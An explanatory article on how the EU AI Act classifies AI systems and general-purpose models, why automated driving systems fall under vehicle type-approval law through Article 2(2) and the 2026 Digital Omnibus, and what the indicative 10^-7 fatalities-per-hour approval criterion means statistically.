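# Automated vehicles and general-purpose AI models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act

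## How the AI Act sorts AI systems and models

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legal scholar Smuha contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most regulators had issued until then.

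Those rules cover, among other things, the AI that drives an automated vehicle (one that can drive itself without supervision under defined conditions) and the large AI models behind products such as chatbots. The Act classes driving AI as a "high-risk AI system" and the most capable of the large models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". "High-risk" applies to systems and "systemic risk" to models, and neither label implies the other, although they sound like steps on one scale.

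### Systems and models

*Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The only type of AI model it defines is the general-purpose AI model, which shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. It does not define "AI model" on its own.

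A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, partly fills the gap. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, models are essential components of AI systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". As a working definition for today's neural networks, they propose that a model is the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them), and that a system is the model plus everything else, including an interface for handling inputs and outputs.

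ChatGPT is a system in this sense, and in 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5. That year the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT because of how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train the model. The authority lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. But as Sun and colleagues point out, the personal data may already have been embedded in the model, and changing the service could not remove it.

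The distinction between models and systems also applies within a car. A neural network trained to spot pedestrians in camera images is a model. Together with the cameras, the software that plans a path and the connection to the brakes, it forms a system. The network does one job, so it is not a general-purpose model, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not apply to it. According to the European Commission's online guidance, an AI agent, which carries out tasks with some independence, will typically contain a general-purpose model and, because it usually has some form of interface, will also be an AI system. The Commission does not say anything more precise than "typically" because people use the word "agent" for quite different things.

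The distinction between models and systems determines who owes which duties. The "provider" is the company that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. If one company builds another's general-purpose model into a product, the model's developer is responsible for the model and the product's maker is responsible for the system. A company that builds its own model into its own product is responsible for both, according to the text of the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

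### High-risk systems

Article 3 defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity". The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, writes in *Risk levels* that the higher the risk of an AI application, the stricter the regulation. But the definition gives no formula for combining probability and severity, so it doesn't establish whether a machine that breaks a worker's finger every month is a higher or lower risk than one that kills a hundred people once in a century.

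Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on what it is for and which product it belongs to, so in practice nobody has to calculate a probability to classify it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels for AI systems. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. Below it are high-risk systems, then limited-risk systems, and finally the many remaining systems with minimal or no risk, including spam filters and most computer games.

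A system can become high-risk by two routes. One is a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications. The other runs through Annex I, a list of EU product laws, and this is the route that matters for vehicles. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) break it into two conditions, both of which must hold:

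- The AI system is itself a product under one of the listed laws, or it is a "safety component" of such a product.
- The product has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, meaning that someone other than the manufacturer checks it against the legal requirements.

Plenty of AI in regulated products therefore stays outside the category. Classification depends largely on what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission illustrates the failure test with household gas appliances. AI that optimises combustion to save energy has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or an explosion. AI that only adjusts the heating schedule to a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome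 of a failure is a cold room or a higher bill.

The guidelines predate an amendment of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment excludes from the category AI that serves only convenience, automation, performance or similar purposes unrelated to safety. But it keeps the failure test and expressly lets it override the exclusion, so a carmaker could hardly avoid the category by describing self-driving software as a convenience feature.

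When the Act's requirements apply directly to a product, the provider of a high-risk AI system has to manage risks, meet quality criteria for training data, write technical documentation and protect the system against cyberattack, among other duties.

### Models with systemic risk

Article 3 of the Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than ordinary speech does. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the companies and users that build on a model.

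A model that could give competent help with a biological weapon to anyone who asked, through every application built on it, is much closer to the definition of systemic risk than a chatbot that gives one person bad tax advice. The bad advice is harmful, but the harm is not systemic.

High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as the leading models improve, and a leading model from 2024 would look ordinary beside those of late 2026. Under *Article 51*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if an evaluation with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, shows such capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article also presumes high-impact capabilities in any general-purpose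 model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate those risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to do so.

An email filter built on one of the most capable models would therefore be a minimal-risk system containing a systemic-risk model, and the model's developer would keep all its duties. The pedestrian detector in the car, by contrast, is part of a high-risk system that contains no general-purpose model.

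### Two traditions of product law

The difference between Annex I's two sections goes back to how European lawmakers wrote the common safety rules that countries need to sell each other goods. For a long time, they tried to put all the technical and administrative requirements in the legislation itself, in great detail, usually because authorities did not trust companies to be rigorous about health and safety. *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the European Commission's handbook on product law, calls this the "Old Approach". Until 1986, such legislation needed unanimous agreement among the member states, which made it very slow to adopt.

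In the *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of 1979, the European Court of Justice held that a member state could keep out goods lawfully sold in another only if they breached an "essential requirement". Since lesser rules could not block trade, there was little reason to harmonise them by law. In 1985 the member states' ministers adopted the "New Approach", under which legislation sets only the essential requirements and European standards bodies work out the technical detail. For example, toy law can require that small parts do not choke a child, while a standard sets the size of the cylinder used to test whether a part is small.

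Following the standards is voluntary. If a manufacturer follows them, its product is presumed to meet the law. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to prove that it does. Manufacturers can often assess simple products themselves, but an independent body assesses riskier ones. In 2008 the EU added common rules on these assessments, the bodies that perform them and checks after sale, and the resulting system became the New Legislative Framework.

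Cars are still regulated under the older technique, which the European Commission attributes to international traditions and agreements that the EU cannot change on its own. Vehicle law works through type-approval. Before sale, a national authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets detailed technical rules, and the manufacturer can then build and sell vehicles of that type. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) also describes the regime as requiring assessment and approval in advance. In aviation, public authorities likewise certify an aircraft type before it enters service.

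Section A of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists 11 laws under the heading "based on the New Legislative Framework", on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Section B lists nine "other" laws, including those on motor vehicles, railways and civil aviation. Roughly, Section A reflects the newer legislative tradition and Section B the older one.

This is only an approximation. Marine equipment is in Section B even though the Commission's handbook covers it as part of the newer framework. Machinery is a clearer example, because the European Union moved it from Section A to Section B in July 2026 to avoid overlapping rules, yet machinery law still works through essential requirements and standards. The common feature of the Section B laws is that, under Article 2(2) of the Act, the requirements for AI in the products they cover come from the sector's own law.

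The AI Act belongs to the newer tradition. Its high-risk rules rely on harmonised standards, independent assessment bodies and the CE mark, the conformity mark on European goods.

### When a risk is small enough

Whichever tradition a law follows, someone has to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. The test for that decision is called an acceptance criterion, and it sets how low the risk remaining after mitigation must be.

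Suppose a company makes AI-controlled lift doors, and its prototype hits a passenger once in every 10,000 closings. Adding a second sensor cuts the rate to once in 2 million. To judge whether the door is safe enough to sell, the company needs an acceptance criterion, which is a decision made beforehand about how much risk to accept. If it decided to accept at most one hit per million closings, the new door passes. In a building where the doors close 2,000 times a day, that criterion would allow one hit every 500 days. This may be fine if a hit usually causes a bruise, but the number is probably wrong if a hit usually causes a broken hip, so a criterion has to cover severity as well as probability. It does not have to be numerical. The company could instead require that the new doors cause no more injuries than the ones it sells now, provided it knows how many injuries those cause.

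If a regulator allowed at most one hit per million closings, that would be a limit on risk. A duty to reduce risk would instead require the company to take every reasonable measure. Suppose the door already meets the limit, but a cheap third sensor would cut the hits by another nine tenths. The company would have to fit the sensor only if it were under the duty. Now suppose the best door anyone can build still hits a passenger once in 100,000 closings. A company that built it would meet the duty, having done all it reasonably could, but the limit would keep the door off the market.

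A duty to reduce risk needs a stopping point, because engineers could always add another sensor. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann explains the Act's controls before sale through the principles of precaution and proportionality, and proportionality gives a company a reason to stop. A law can also combine a limit on risk with a duty to reduce it. Or it can require a company to set its own acceptance criterion, which constrains the company much less than a figure in the law would.

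### Timetable

The Act's rules start to apply in stages. Under the original schedule, all of them would have applied by August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements. The European Union said this was largely because the technical standards were late and member states were late in setting up their national authorities. Late standards are a weakness of the newer tradition, because when a law leaves the detail to standards, companies have little to work from until the standards exist. The requirements for the sensitive uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products on 2 August 2028.

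| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models start to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties against providers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products start to apply |

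## The clause that sends automated vehicles to vehicle law

A driverless shuttle that carries passengers between a railway station and a hospital depends on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within set operating conditions. Article 6(1) of the AI Act determines whether the ADS is high-risk, and Article 2(2) determines which of the Act's rules apply if it is.

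### Why a driving system is high-risk

Under Article 6(1), the ADS has to be either a safety component of the shuttle or itself a regulated product. Either its purpose or the consequences of its failure can make it a safety component, and the European Union kept both tests when it amended the definition in July 2026.

The new exclusion for automation and convenience in Article 6(1a) would not cover the shuttle's ADS, because the failure test in Article 6(1b) overrides it and an ADS that detects a cyclist half a second late can kill them. This holds even if the shuttle's maker, who as provider decides the intended purpose, describes the ADS as a way to run a bus service without paying drivers.

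In its draft guidelines, the European Commission counts late reactions, missed detections and performance that drifts over time as malfunctions. It gives lane assistance as an example from vehicles. A carmaker may intend lane assistance only to make driving more pleasant, but it can still be a safety component because it could steer the car into a collision. A system that does all the steering certainly meets the same failure test, but software that chooses music for the passengers does not.

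Article 6(1) also requires the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The phrase comes from the newer style of product law, in which an independent "notified body" assesses products, whereas vehicles go to a public approval authority. This difference probably doesn't matter, because under the Commission's guidelines mechanisms equivalent to third-party assessment also count, and the decisive factor is strict scrutiny before sale. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs also treats type-approval as meeting the condition. The ADS is therefore a high-risk AI system.

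### What Article 2(2) leaves out

The high-risk label brings almost no duties for the shuttle, though it would bring many if the same company made an AI-controlled medical device. Vehicle law is listed in Section B of Annex I, and for high-risk systems in Section B products, "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply". Article 6(1) is the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, Article 60a lets countries permit tests in real traffic, and most of Articles 102 to 112 amend other EU laws. Articles 57 to 59, on regulatory sandboxes (test environments that an authority supervises), also apply, but only to the extent that vehicle law has incorporated the Act's high-risk requirements.

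The list leaves out Articles 8 to 15, which contain those requirements. If they applied, the shuttle's maker would have to meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation and cybersecurity. It would also have to keep records, inform the shuttle's operator, make human oversight possible and ensure that the ADS is accurate and robust. These requirements do not bind the maker directly, and neither do the Act's duties to run a quality management system, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. Vehicle law may impose some of the same obligations, but vehicle authorities then enforce them under that law.

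Because Article 2(2) covers only high-risk systems, the Act regulates a chatbot in the shuttle more directly than the software that drives the shuttle. A chatbot that answers passengers' questions about connections is not high-risk, so the Act's ordinary rules apply to it, and its provider has to make sure passengers know they are talking to a machine.

Squire Patton Boggs also pointed out in December 2025 that a vehicle part can fall under two product laws at once. Radio equipment law is in Section A, so a part with a radio might bring the Act's requirements back in. The firm found nothing in the legislation on how to handle the overlap. The Omnibus has since made this less likely. Under the new Article 6(1c), a product doesn't count if it needs third-party assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with other radio signals.

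### A duty to take the requirements into account

The Act's requirements can still reach the shuttle through Articles 107 and 109, each of which adds a paragraph to a vehicle law. Article 107 amends Regulation 2018/858, the framework law on type-approval, and concerns the delegated acts with which the Commission updates the list of requirements a vehicle must meet. Article 109 amends Regulation 2019/2144, on general vehicle safety, and concerns the implementing acts that set technical specifications for automated vehicles. The Commission adopts both kinds of act as secondary legislation, under powers that the main law gives it.

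The key words are the same in both articles. When the Commission adopts such an act on AI systems that are safety components, the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 "shall be taken into account" (European Commission, *Article 109*).

On an ordinary reading of those words, the duty is real but weak. Suppose the Commission is drafting new rules for driverless shuttles and considers the Act's requirements on training data. If it decides that driving tests would reveal any defect that poor data could cause, and so leaves data out of the rules, it has still taken the requirements into account. It would breach the duty only if it never considered them.

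The duty also applies only when the Commission adopts new vehicle rules. Neither article obliges it to do so or sets a date, and the existing rules stay in force in the meantime. Recital 49, which the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII* reproduces beside these articles, supports this reading. The Commission is to consider the requirements in light of each sector's technical and regulatory characteristics, and "without interfering with existing governance", assessment, enforcement or authorities.

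Some evidence supports a stronger reading. One recital of the Omnibus states that the Section B laws "will, in due course, incorporate" requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. Squire Patton Boggs also considers it "very likely" that vehicle rules will align with the Act. Taylor Wessing, writing in March 2025, was less sure how fully they would align. But "in due course" is too vague to be a deadline, and although a recital can help a court interpret an article, it can't create a deadline that the article lacks.

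The rest of the Omnibus supports the weaker reading, because lawmakers who use two different phrases in one law usually mean different things by them. The Omnibus amends seven articles of the EU's aviation law, using "taken into account" each time, but for machinery it requires the Commission to ensure that the Act's requirements "are reflected".

### Whether any vehicle rule has carried it out

None seems to have done so yet. The Omnibus made Articles 102 to 110 apply from 27 July 2026, so by early December the duty had applied for only about four months. The Commission had used both powers in March 2026, shortly before the duty began.

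The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules on automated driving under the power that Article 109 covers. Until then, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The Commission added technical requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space, and prepared the way for lifting the limit for it. One of the tests checks that a person outside the car can override or deactivate the system, which resembles the AI Act's requirement of human oversight. But the recitals, which give the Commission's reasons, do not mention the AI Act.

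Three weeks later, the European Commission adopted a delegated act under the power that Article 107 covers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) put automated valet parking and driver assistance on the list for type-approval in unlimited numbers. Its recitals don't mention the AI Act either.

The duty did not apply to either regulation, so neither breached it. However, the AI Act had been in force for more than a year and a half, and the Commission could have considered its requirements early. The two regulations are therefore weak evidence that the Commission was in no hurry. No later act under either power appears to have put the duty into practice.

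In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted Regulation No 185, on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The Commission's delegated act of March added an earlier UN regulation, on driver assistance, to the EU's type-approval list. If the Commission does the same with No 185, which may happen soon, it will have to take the AI Act's requirements into account.

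### Tests on public roads and new dates

Article 60a is the most practical change in the Omnibus for a company developing a shuttle. The original Act provided for real-world testing only for the sensitive uses in Annex III. The Omnibus extended such testing to products in both sections of Annex I, with a separate regime for Section B.

Under Article 60a, a company can test only if a member state chooses to allow it. Member states may do so alone or together, but each must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The framework must include many of the safeguards that apply to other real-world tests under the Act and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The company must then agree a test plan with the competent authority. A member state that allows tests must also get its authorities to cooperate and remove practical obstacles, including in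 their procedures for access to public infrastructure.

The stated purpose of the tests is to check whether a system conforms to Articles 8 to 15. A company could therefore test its shuttle on a public road against requirements that the shuttle does not have to meet. This makes sense if vehicle law later adopts those requirements, as the European Union expects, because companies could use the tests to prepare. Otherwise, checking conformity is mainly a way to get permission for road tests.

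It is less clear how Article 60a fits with existing rules on road tests. The tests have to comply with vehicle law, but "to the extent necessary to enable the testing", vehicle law must not prevent them. Governments could read that phrase broadly to attract developers or narrowly out of caution.

The high-risk rules for Annex I products now apply from 2 August 2028. The new date changes little for the shuttle's maker, since the high-risk label brings few duties. It also does not postpone the Commission's duty, because Articles 107 and 109 refer to "safety components", a term the Act already defines, and do not depend on whether the high-risk classification applies yet.

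### Why machinery got a deadline

The European Union moved machinery to Section B, citing overlapping rules and the "specific nature" of the sector. Lifts and medical devices also have their own specialised laws but stayed in Section A, so the negotiations explain the difference better than those reasons do.

The European Parliament had wanted to go much further. On 26 March 2026 it adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2026). According to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*, it would have deleted Section A and moved all its laws to Section B. Medical devices, toys and lifts would then have been treated the same way as cars.

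Just before the final round of talks, Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* reported that the countries objecting included Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, supported simplification but "not deregulation". Germany took a middle position, wanting industrial products moved and the rest left in Section A. According to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, Chancellor Friedrich Merz had told German chief executives that he would try to free industrial AI from a regulatory "straightjacket".

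The negotiators reached agreement on 7 May, after nine hours. The Parliament's lead negotiator, Arba Kokalari, said the Parliament had asked to transfer 12 laws and the Council, which represents the member states, had accepted only the one on machinery. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* describes the transfer as a key German demand. Kokalari denied that it was a concession to Germany alone, since many European companies had complained about the rules for machines.

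As a safeguard for the transfer, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to machinery law. These must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. They must also reflect its articles on quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, none of which Articles 107 and 109 mention. The new requirements must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028, when the Act's own rules would have started to apply to machines. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concluded from the planned safeguards that lawmakers did not intend to deregulate industrial AI completely.

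The sectors that stayed in Section A got a smaller concession. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that identify where a sector's own law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does. In those cases it can limit the Act's overlapping requirements, provided that overall protection doesn't fall. Bracy's report on the May agreement listed connected cars among the sectors that would benefit, but the final text covers only Section A laws, so it excludes type-approval law. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE complained in *AI omnibus* (2026) that makers of medical devices still faced overlapping duties, although the Commission had proposed a solution in December 2025.

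| | Machinery | Vehicles | Medical devices, toys and lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section of Annex I | B, since July 2026 | B | A |
| Do Articles 8 to 15 bind the maker directly? | No | No | Yes, from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission limits them |
| What must the Commission do? | Adopt acts in which the requirements "are reflected" | Take the requirements into account if it adopts new rules | Adopt acts that limit overlapping requirements |
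| Deadline | New requirements apply by 2 August 2028 | None | Adoption by 2 August 2027 |

So a robot on a car assembly line will have to meet binding AI requirements by August 2028, while the self-driving car it helps to build may not have to. Probably nobody intended this difference. Moving machinery to Section B without a safeguard would have removed protection that the Act had already promised, and the European Union wrote that it wanted "to avoid a legal gap". Vehicles had been in Section B from the start, so the Omnibus removed no protection that the negotiators had to replace.

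### Double regulation or a gap

Supporters of the sectoral approach see Article 2(2) as a way to avoid regulating the same product twice. A shuttle already needs approval from an authority with expertise in brakes, steering and traffic. A second assessment under the AI Act would cost money and could produce conflicting demands. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry lobby, estimates that a typical small or medium-sized machinery company will save up to €600,000 in its first year by avoiding duplicate compliance work. The estimate is for a different sector, but duplicate assessments would create the same kinds of costs for vehicle makers. Squire Patton Boggs also reported concern in several industries that there would not be enough notified bodies to carry out the AI Act's assessments, which vehicle makers don't need.

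When the Omnibus agreement came out, Agustin Reyna of the European consumer organisation BEUC said it removed critical AI systems from the rules and created "dangerous loopholes", according to Bracy. Reyna was talking about the 2026 changes, but the objection applies at least as well to vehicles, which lack the safeguard that machinery got. Taylor Wessing noted in 2025 that existing vehicle rules covered traditional safety issues, including some aspects of AI, but did not explicitly address AI-specific risks.

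The European Union's own Omnibus gives the critics an argument. It lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as risks specific to AI, and states that the Act's requirements complement the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them". If so, applying the Act's requirements to vehicles would not strictly be double regulation, although a company might still have to produce two sets of paperwork.

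Suppose the shuttle's pedestrian detector was trained on images that included very few wheelchair users, and so recognises them later than other people. The AI Act's data requirements would require the maker to look for such biases, which could affect people's safety or lead to discrimination. A type-approval test might also reveal the problem, but only if the test included a wheelchair user. Accident statistics might not reveal it for years, because wheelchair users are a small share of pedestrians.

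The argument about double regulation is therefore strongest for ordinary physical safety, where an approval authority can test whether the shuttle stops in time. It is weaker for training data quality and discrimination, which are harder to check from the outside. Other laws cover some of these issues. For example, EU data protection law applies to personal data that a vehicle collects, whichever section of Annex I covers the vehicle.

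Whether the rest of the gap closes depends on the Commission's next vehicle rules. Article 112, one of the few articles that apply to vehicles, also requires the Commission to review the Act. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the Commission must consider the need for amendments by 2028 and every four years after that, and it could propose further requirements for vehicles then.

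## Approving a driverless vehicle: the rule of 10^-7 fatalities per hour

The AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to the shuttle between the station and the hospital, so its maker has to show under vehicle law that it is safe enough. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving an ADS. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run between two fixed points, and automated valet parking.

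The maker applies to a national approval authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). The authority can leave much of the checking to a technical service, a testing organisation that acts on its behalf. Once the shuttle is approved, the maker can sell it, but member states keep the right to regulate driverless vehicles in traffic and in local transport. The shuttle may therefore need a further permit before it can carry passengers.

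| Step | What the maker does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Information document | Describes the ADS, where it can drive and the acceptance criteria | The authority assesses the content |
| Safety concept | Argues that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk | The authority or its technical service makes spot checks |
| Audit of the safety management system | Shows how the company manages safety from design to scrapping | The authority issues a certificate for up to three years |
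| Scenario tests | Declares the limits of the ADS | The authority chooses the test parameters and conducts or witnesses the tests |
| In-service reporting | Reports accidents, faults and yearly totals | The authority can demand data and withdraw the certificate |

### What the maker hands over

The information document describes the ADS, its sensors and the acceptance criteria the maker has chosen. It also sets out the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and times for which the maker designed the ADS. The maker decides how wide the ODD is. If the maker limits the shuttle to daylight, speeds of up to 30 km/h and weather without snow, the authority has no reason to test normal driving in snow, but the ADS must still recognise when snow starts to fall and stop the shuttle in the safest place it can.

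A larger documentation package explains the safety concept. The concept has to cover faults, such as a broken camera cable, and situations in which every part works but the ADS still makes a mistake, for example because low sun blinds the camera. The authority checks that the argument for safety is "understandable and logical", that the shuttle contains the measures described, and that the maker's validation covers enough scenarios. It does this through spot checks and does not repeat the whole analysis. The most sensitive material stays with the maker, which has to let inspectors read it.

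The authority also audits the company's safety management system, which is the processes the company uses to design, test, monitor and update its ADS, including its arrangements with suppliers. The shuttle cannot get approval unless the company holds a valid certificate for this system.

If all this satisfies the authority, the regulation treats the remaining risk as acceptable for the shuttle to enter service. The maker remains responsible for the safety of the ADS throughout its life.

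### Unreasonable risk

The whole procedure depends on the definition of unreasonable risk in Article 2, point 28. A risk is unreasonable if, inside the ODD, occupants and other road users face a higher overall level of risk than they would from a human-driven vehicle providing a comparable service in comparable situations.

This makes the standard relative. If comparable human-driven buses on the streets around the hospital are involved in one death per 20 million hours, a shuttle carries an unreasonable risk at one death per 15 million hours but not at one per 25 million. A more dangerous shuttle would meet the standard in a city with more dangerous buses.

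Besides an overall comparison, Annex III, on assessment, requires the maker to show that the ADS does not increase risk in any of the safety-relevant scenarios. A shuttle might halve deaths overall because it never drives drunk or tired, yet hit more cyclists at roundabouts than a bus driver would. It would satisfy the definition, where the word "overall" seems to let a maker trade one danger against another, but it would fail this test. How much the test adds depends on how finely the maker divides up the scenarios. In a broad category such as "junctions", good and bad performance can cancel out, while for one as narrow as "cyclists at roundabouts in the rain" there may be no data on human drivers to compare with.

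Annex II, point 7.1.1 then leaves the choice of test to the manufacturer, which "shall define the acceptance criteria". The manufacturer must take into account, where available, accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art in technology. The regulation does not specify how much weight to give each.

### The number in the footnote

A footnote to the words "existing accident data" gives 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation as an example of an "indicative" criterion that "could be considered" when an automated driving system enters the market. The European Commission derived the figure from EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another metric or method if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

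The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, interpreted the regulation with experts from a Commission working group on motor vehicles. The resulting guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), describes the footnote as "merely one example of a possible use of accident data". According to the guidance, the regulation contains no specific criterion, metric or approach, and the manufacturer's criteria may even be qualitative. The guidance is voluntary and cannot create new duties, but on this point it follows the regulation's wording closely.

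The maker also picks the human-driven service to compare with. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest buses for a shuttle, taxis for a robotaxi, trucks for hub-to-hub transport and ordinary parking for valet parking. If there are no data on a truly comparable service, the maker can propose expert judgement to the authority instead of using data on a different one.

Ciuffo and colleagues also list weaknesses of the number. It is an average for the whole transport system, so it does not fit any particular vehicle or ODD. Accident totals do not separate careful drivers from the rest or show what the latest safety technology could prevent. A maker could allow for this by choosing a stricter threshold. Ciuffo and colleagues add that the public is less willing to accept crashes by driverless vehicles than by conventional ones, and that it may be good practice to tighten the criteria over time.

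The footnote's figure of 10^-7 does not bind a maker that prefers a higher one. Suppose the shuttle's maker finds that local buses are involved in 3 × 10^-7 deaths per hour and sets its criterion at 2 × 10^-7. The authority cannot refuse approval merely because this exceeds 10^-7. But it must check whether the acceptance criteria are "appropriate", so it could object that the bus data are poor or that the maker ignored the level of safety that careful drivers achieve.

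An earlier draft looked much stricter. The main text of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), which also contains comments from industry and governments, set an indicative target of at most 10^-9 hazardous errors per hour. The Commission derived it from "minimum endogenous mortality", a principle best known in railway engineering. Under this principle, a new technology may add only a small fraction to the death rate of the age group least likely to die of natural causes, roughly children and young teenagers. A common version allows one extra death per 100,000 people a year, which is about 10^-9 per person per hour.

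The old target counted hazardous errors rather than deaths, and most hazardous errors kill nobody, so it was more than 100 times as strict. It would have allowed a thousand vehicles, each driving 10 hours a day, one hazardous error between them every 274 years, which perhaps no developer could have demonstrated. The final version compares the ADS with human drivers, which is at least a standard that people already tolerate.

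### What the number means for a fleet

Those thousand vehicles run 1,000 × 10 × 365 = 3.65 million hours a year. At 10^-7 deaths per hour, the expected number of deaths is about 0.37 a year, or one every two years and nine months.

Deaths this rare make a fleet's early record weak evidence of its safety. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(-λT). A fleet that exactly meets the criterion has a 69% chance of no deaths in its first year. A fleet three times as dangerous still has a 33% chance, so a first year without deaths hardly distinguishes the two.

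To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 10^-7, the operator needs to log enough hours without a death that a fleet at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(-λT) to 0.05 gives T = ln(20)/λ, or about 30 million hours, which would take the thousand vehicles more than eight years. One death during that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, or 13 years. A company with 100 test vehicles would need 82 years without a death, so nobody can establish the rate by test driving before approval. Even the eight-year record would cover many versions of the software, and it would be hard to judge how well the oldest hours represent the newest version.

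At an average of 50 km/h, 10^-7 deaths per hour equals 2 deaths per billion km. About 20,000 people a year have died on EU roads recently. For the EU average to be as low as 2 deaths per billion km, each of the EU's 450 million inhabitants, including children, would have to drive about 22,000 km a year, and Europeans drive far less than that. If they drive 3 to 4 trillion km a year in total, which is only a rough estimate, the average is 5 to 7 deaths per billion km. The footnote's figure would then be about a third of the average, which is better than human drivers but not by a huge margin. The average includes motorcyclists, drunk drivers and country roads at night, so it is a poor benchmark for a hospital shuttle.

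The comparison changes with speed. A shuttle that averages 15 km/h can meet the hourly criterion and still cause 6.7 deaths per billion km, more than three times as many as a vehicle that meets it at 50 km/h. Ciuffo and colleagues also accept deaths per kilometre or per trip, and rates of injury or collision. The company therefore makes a substantial decision about safety when it chooses the unit.

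### Three ways to estimate the remaining risk

Test driving alone cannot show that a vehicle meets the rule of 10^-7 fatalities per hour, so Ciuffo and colleagues describe three approaches that an authority could accept. A manufacturer may combine them or use a different approach.

One approach is to simulate scenarios. The maker collects normal and critical situations from the ODD, varies their details, adds realistic weaknesses such as sensor noise, and weights each scenario by how often it occurs on real roads. If a simulated shuttle hits a pedestrian in one of 10,000 runs of a scenario that occurs once in 1,000 hours, that scenario adds one collision per 10 million hours to the total. Simulation is far faster than driving, but the total omits any dangerous scenario that the maker has not thought of.

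Another approach is to replay whole trips from the maker's real test drives with a particular version of the software. The maker can then estimate the collisions that version would have had and their severity, and compare them with those of human drivers. The replays also reveal near misses, which the maker can add to its simulation scenarios. Recordings of real trips include oddities that an engineer would not invent, but they contain few rare events.

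The remaining approach uses only real-world testing and breaks a failure down into parts. Suppose an ADS fails to detect a pedestrian only if its camera and its laser scanner both miss them, and each sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. Showing with 95% confidence that one sensor misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, whereas showing the one-in-a-million rate directly would take about 3 million.

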